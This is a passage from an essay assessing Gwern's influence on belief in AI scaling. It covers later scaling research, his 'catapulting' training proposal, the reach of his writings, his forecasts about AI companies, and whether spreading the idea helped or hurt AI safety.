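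Reinforcement learning follows a different scaling curve from the losses on Gwern's list. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, so more compute on the same recipe eventually stops helping. The scaling was still predictable, since they could forecast the rest of a run from its early part.

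Gains from better algorithms are harder to separate from compute. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, the group led by Neil Thompson, whose cost projections Gwern had dismissed, tried to find out which innovations were responsible. In *Linkpost On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they report that most of the innovations they tested gave small gains at any scale, less than tenfold combined. The paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, accounts for a gain of 6,930 times. On a logarithmic scale, close to 90% of that gain comes from innovations that help more as compute grows, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers.

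*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Mixture-of-experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. The larger gain needs both the idea and the compute, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. The best ideas may also be hard to find with little compute. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

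These results support Gwern in that they make compute more important than a simple count of clever ideas would suggest. But they weaken his claim that older recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, "probably would've worked" and that Transformers were mostly a matter of efficiency. If the efficiency gap widens with every increase in compute, an LSTM version of GPT-3 might have worked only at a price nobody would have paid.

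Any percentage split of progress since 2024 between pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference and algorithms would be mostly guesswork, but pretraining is clearly no longer the only source. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. Gwern anticipated some of this in May 2022, when he singled out "inner-monologue" prompting, in which a model writes down its reasoning, and suggested that a model could improve by training on its own best answers.

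### Gwern's amendment

Gwern hasn't given up on scaling. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, last revised in June 2026, he writes that deep learning has begun to look like the final AI paradigm. But he also lists things it doesn't explain, such as why networks need so much more text than children do and why adversarial examples persist after a decade of attempts to fix them.

His answer reverses part of the mechanism he proposed in 2020, when he argued that large amounts of varied data force a network to stop memorising and start understanding. He now thinks that heavy memorising traps the network in a collection of facts and shortcuts. These work well on common cases, so training does little to push it beyond them. He returns to arithmetic, this time as an example of something that ordinary training still fails to teach language models properly.

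He proposes a far larger network, with more than 10 trillion and perhaps 100 trillion parameters, trained on only about 100 million words of carefully filtered text. The learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change after each batch, would repeatedly rise very high and then fall. The high phases are meant to "catapult" the network out of its memorised solution and towards one that generalises.

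Something similar does happen in simple networks. Meltzer, Chen and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, proved for a class of small models that at certain high learning rates the training loss first grows exponentially and then drops quickly to a small value. But their proof concerns the training loss, and Gwern's claim requires the network to reach a solution that also works far outside its training data.

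Gwern suggests some small-scale tests. Researchers could train small models on arithmetic, score them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems and check whether catapulting changes the exponent of the scaling law, which would make its advantage grow with scale. Or they could train a small image network with catapulting and see whether it resists adversarial examples, which few existing theories would predict. Kim and colleagues' results with strong weight decay fit the general idea, but Gwern says there is essentially no research on language models of the size he has in mind.

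He rates the proposal "unlikely" to be right, and the blogger Sean Goedecke has noted how little public attention it has received. Gwern expected it to be unpopular because a catapulted run would look like a failure at first. That also makes the idea hard to refute, since its defenders could always say a disappointing run had stopped too soon.

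## How much did the bibliography spread the belief in scaling?

In May 2022 Gwern still called scaling "a minority paradigm" in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. In 2026 Beren wrote in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that people often think of scaling laws as "obvious and almost trivial", and that the idea is now the foundation of the AI industry. Gwern had argued for scaling in the bibliography, the subreddit and the essay, which had very different audiences.

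### The bibliography and the subreddit

Judging by public reactions, the bibliography reached few people. Gwern's LessWrong post announcing it drew 35 points and nine comments, five of them his own. Two of the other four were about a technical fault that had left the link out of the post. In another, Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, recommended his own database of AI systems. Only one reader in the thread thanked Gwern for the list. Elsewhere on LessWrong, someone who was just starting to work through it called it "super, super useful", and a commenter on Villalobos's 2023 review for Epoch AI pointed readers to it.

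Many people probably used the reading list without commenting, so the comments undercount its users. But someone who opens a page of 160 links about scaling usually already thinks the subject is worth reading about. The bibliography is therefore more likely to have given references to people who believed in scaling than to have persuaded anyone new.

The subreddit, */r/mlscaling*, was bigger, with 11,583 subscribers in a copy from around the end of November 2024, four years after Gwern founded it. We can't tell from one count how many joined before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Subscribing also takes only one click, and the forum wasn't especially busy. Its nine newest posts covered ten days and had 54 comments in total. The most popular was a complaint that OpenAI's GPT-4o was getting worse.

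### The essay's readers

The evidence is better for *The Scaling Hypothesis*, because named people have publicly recommended it. In April 2022 Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote a popular online textbook on neural networks, "very highly recommended" it on Twitter. A year later Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, tweeted that he had probably shared it "more than any other post" and that it was still essential reading. upcarta, a site that collects recommendations, has copies of both posts.

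Later in 2023, Clifford helped prepare the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park as the British prime minister's representative, so at least one person with influence over government policy knew the essay well and passed it on. However, Nielsen posted almost two years after GPT-3, and Clifford five months after the launch of ChatGPT. Their posts show that people kept reading the essay, but provide little evidence about whether it changed minds in 2020, when its argument was unpopular.

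Samuel Albanie came to believe in scaling closer to that time. His *Reflections on 2025* describes how he spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021 a simple system beat his approach because it used far more compute in pretraining. He spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock and ended it convinced. He credits Moravec and the AI researcher Richard Sutton with the theory behind what had happened, and doesn't mention Gwern.

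This is only one man's account, but it suggests a limit to what essays can do, because he already knew the literature on scaling and it hadn't convinced him. He thinks people have to see scale win in a field they know too well to be easily impressed, and for many senior engineers that happened only in 2025. Gwern, too, had known Moravec's argument for well over a decade before GPT-3 convinced him.

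Research papers offer only weak evidence of the essay's influence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a widely discussed policy paper, uses "Scaling Hypothesis" as an established term for the expectation that scale will remain a main determinant of what models can do, and that scaling existing methods will keep producing new capabilities. This is a milder claim than Gwern's, which is about general intelligence. The use of the term also doesn't show where people learned it, and Gwern presented the hypothesis as an old idea. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes AI's recent success to scaling and cites Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* for the theoretical argument.

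### Did Gwern influence the people building AGI?

The strongest claim comes from *Gwern*, the interview Dwarkesh Patel released in November 2024, in which he introduced Gwern as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI". Patel has interviewed many people at AI companies and may well know what they read, but he named nobody, and he was introducing a guest he admired. In his notes on the interview, Gwern wrote more modestly that he had wanted to get "my small part of the story" on the record.

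The order of events rules out the strongest reading of Patel's claim. Moravec was making the case for compute in 1976. Albanie recounts that Moravec estimated the human optic nerve does about ten billion edge-detecting operations a second, over a million times more than Stanford's computers could do at the time. In 1998 Moravec estimated that human-level thought would take roughly 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, and predicted that affordable machines would reach this in the 2020s. Legg was extrapolating those trends before DeepMind was founded in 2010.

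The people who built GPT-3 also believed in scaling before Gwern wrote about it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote a 2018 analysis of the growth in computing used for AI and, with Kaplan and others, the January 2020 scaling-law paper. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever saying in the summer of 2019 that if a network gets enough compute and data, "it will do amazing things". Baidu's measurements dated from 2017 and Sutton's essay from 2019. OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by the time Gwern started writing.

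In the essay, Gwern describes OpenAI as already betting on an important truth that its rivals had missed, so he can't have given OpenAI its belief in scaling.

A narrower version of Patel's claim is still plausible. Many people now at AI companies were students or worked in other fields in 2020, and the essay could have drawn some of them into AI. Showing how many would require testimony from them.

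Many others also saw what GPT-3 implied. In October 2020 OpenAI and Stanford held a workshop on large language models, summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). One participant said that the growth in ability with size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several expected it to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. Another compared such models to particle-accelerator experiments, a comparison Gwern also used for his subreddit that month. Either could have borrowed it from the other, but it is obvious enough that they could have thought of it independently.

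Companies also had commercial reasons to scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, gives two reasons why many institutions had begun building large models, neither of which depends on anyone having read an essay: scaling laws made the results predictable, and the models could go into products that make money, such as search engines.

### What Gwern added

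Gwern's contribution was mostly synthesis and timing. *The Bitter Lesson* is about a thousand words long and argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, without scaling curves. Kaplan and colleagues published scaling curves but wrote for specialists. Gwern combined the curves with the history and with results from games, robotics and image generation, gave the pattern a memorable name, and told general readers what it might mean for the next decade.

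He also did this when it was unpopular. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he describes the early consensus with the title of nostalgebraist's blog post, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". It may have been unpopular for less time than he suggests. By his own account, by the end of 2020 samples from GPT-3 had been impressing people for months, the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying that they had expected it all along.

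Some people, such as nost, accepted that the new language models were a huge advance but still thought that most of the advance had come with the smallest models. Gwern's side of this dispute needed someone to argue it publicly and at length, and few people outside OpenAI were doing so.

### What he expected the companies to do

In the essay, Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He believed that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to overtake OpenAI but "lack a vision". He thought Google Brain was too practical and DeepMind held only the weak scaling hypothesis. If the essay had been as persuasive as Patel suggests, this forecast should soon have looked wrong. But in late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Gwern noted that nobody else had announced a dense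 model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which has 17 billion parameters, about a tenth of GPT-3's size.

DeepMind announced Gopher, 1.6 times the size of GPT-3, in December 2021, so it was willing to scale. But the paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), gives some support to Gwern's view of DeepMind's philosophy. It reports large gains from size in medicine, science and the humanities but smaller ones in mathematics and logical reasoning, and concludes that scale alone is unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of reasoning.

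By May 2022 Gwern was writing that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. Elsewhere, he defended part of his forecast by arguing that rivals had imitated GPT-3 but none had attempted another hundredfold jump, because nobody in charge truly believed in it. This fairly describes model size, but it is much easier to defend than his original claim that Google's researchers would be too stubborn to try to catch up until it was too late.

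Gwern's next forecast about the companies was worse. In 2022 he expected the big companies to be "too terrified of PR" to let the public use their best models directly. He thought they would use those models behind the scenes to improve search results, and that startups would build the striking applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later. Gwern now calls his forecast "the most important wrong prediction" of the set and describes the launch as a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the big companies into dropping their restraint. Google merged its two AI laboratories and told them to concentrate on Gemini, a competitor to ChatGPT.

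Gwern says he doesn't feel bad about missing it, since nobody at OpenAI foresaw how popular a slightly better model with a convenient web page would be. That is a reasonable excuse for missing the date and the product, but a weaker one for getting the general forecast wrong. In 2020 he had already asked whether some organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, but he then assumed that the companies would stay cautious.

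In the 2020 essay, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people calmly discussed models 100 times larger, trained on video and robotics as well as text and able to act as agents. In October 2025 he added a note: "Roughly, yes." He had also dismissed talk of a military Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that the American military didn't even let its developers use the standard deep-learning software. In November 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended such a programme to acquire AGI, and members of *r/mlscaling* discussed it.

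Gwern also misjudged China, which he called "overrated probably" in 2022. In the same week that members of his subreddit were discussing the commission's proposal, they also shared the news that a preview of DeepSeek's R1 had beaten OpenAI's o1-preview on mathematics tests.

Google DeepMind has since come to mostly agree with Gwern. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* names the scaling of compute and data, along with more efficient algorithms, as key drivers of progress. But by Gwern's account, Google changed its priorities because of a rival's product, even though the arguments for scaling had been available for years.

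### Did the publicity help or harm safety?

People who worry about AI risk have reason to be grateful for Gwern's early warning. In 2020 he told readers that systems far more capable than GPT-3 might arrive within the decade. He also told them to disregard researchers' reassurances, because researchers would have offered the same ones whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. Anyone who believed him had more than two years before ChatGPT to change careers, start safety research or think about policy.

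Belief in scaling also gave regulators something to measure. Nobody can reliably tell before training which dangerous abilities a model will have, but developers know roughly how much compute they plan to use. *Frontier AI Regulation* therefore suggests, as one option, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which it estimates would cost around $100 million or more. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government. Such a rule makes sense only if compute is a fair guide to capability. This benefit came from the general idea of scaling, though, and Gwern was one of many people spreading it.

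The case that Gwern did harm can start from his own premises. He opens the essay's section on the future with a quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued that the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that one could be built. Wiener wrote that scientists are about halfway to solving a problem once they know it has an answer. Gwern then argues that OpenAI's competitors had everything they needed except conviction. He estimates that models with trillions of parameters might cost only $10 million to $100 million. If conviction was all the competitors lacked, an essay that gave it to the wrong reader would have sped up the race.

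OpenAI had already published the case for scaling in its papers on scaling laws and GPT-3. The companies that could spend $100 million employed specialists who could read them. Gwern also expected few organisations to change course, so he had little reason to think he was starting a race.

There is little direct evidence of Gwern's effect in either direction, and most of the arguments concern other people. The closest parallel is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an interest in saying so, but he was in a position to know what influenced OpenAI's founding. Nobody of similar standing has publicly credited Gwern's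 essay with bringing about a laboratory or a large training run.
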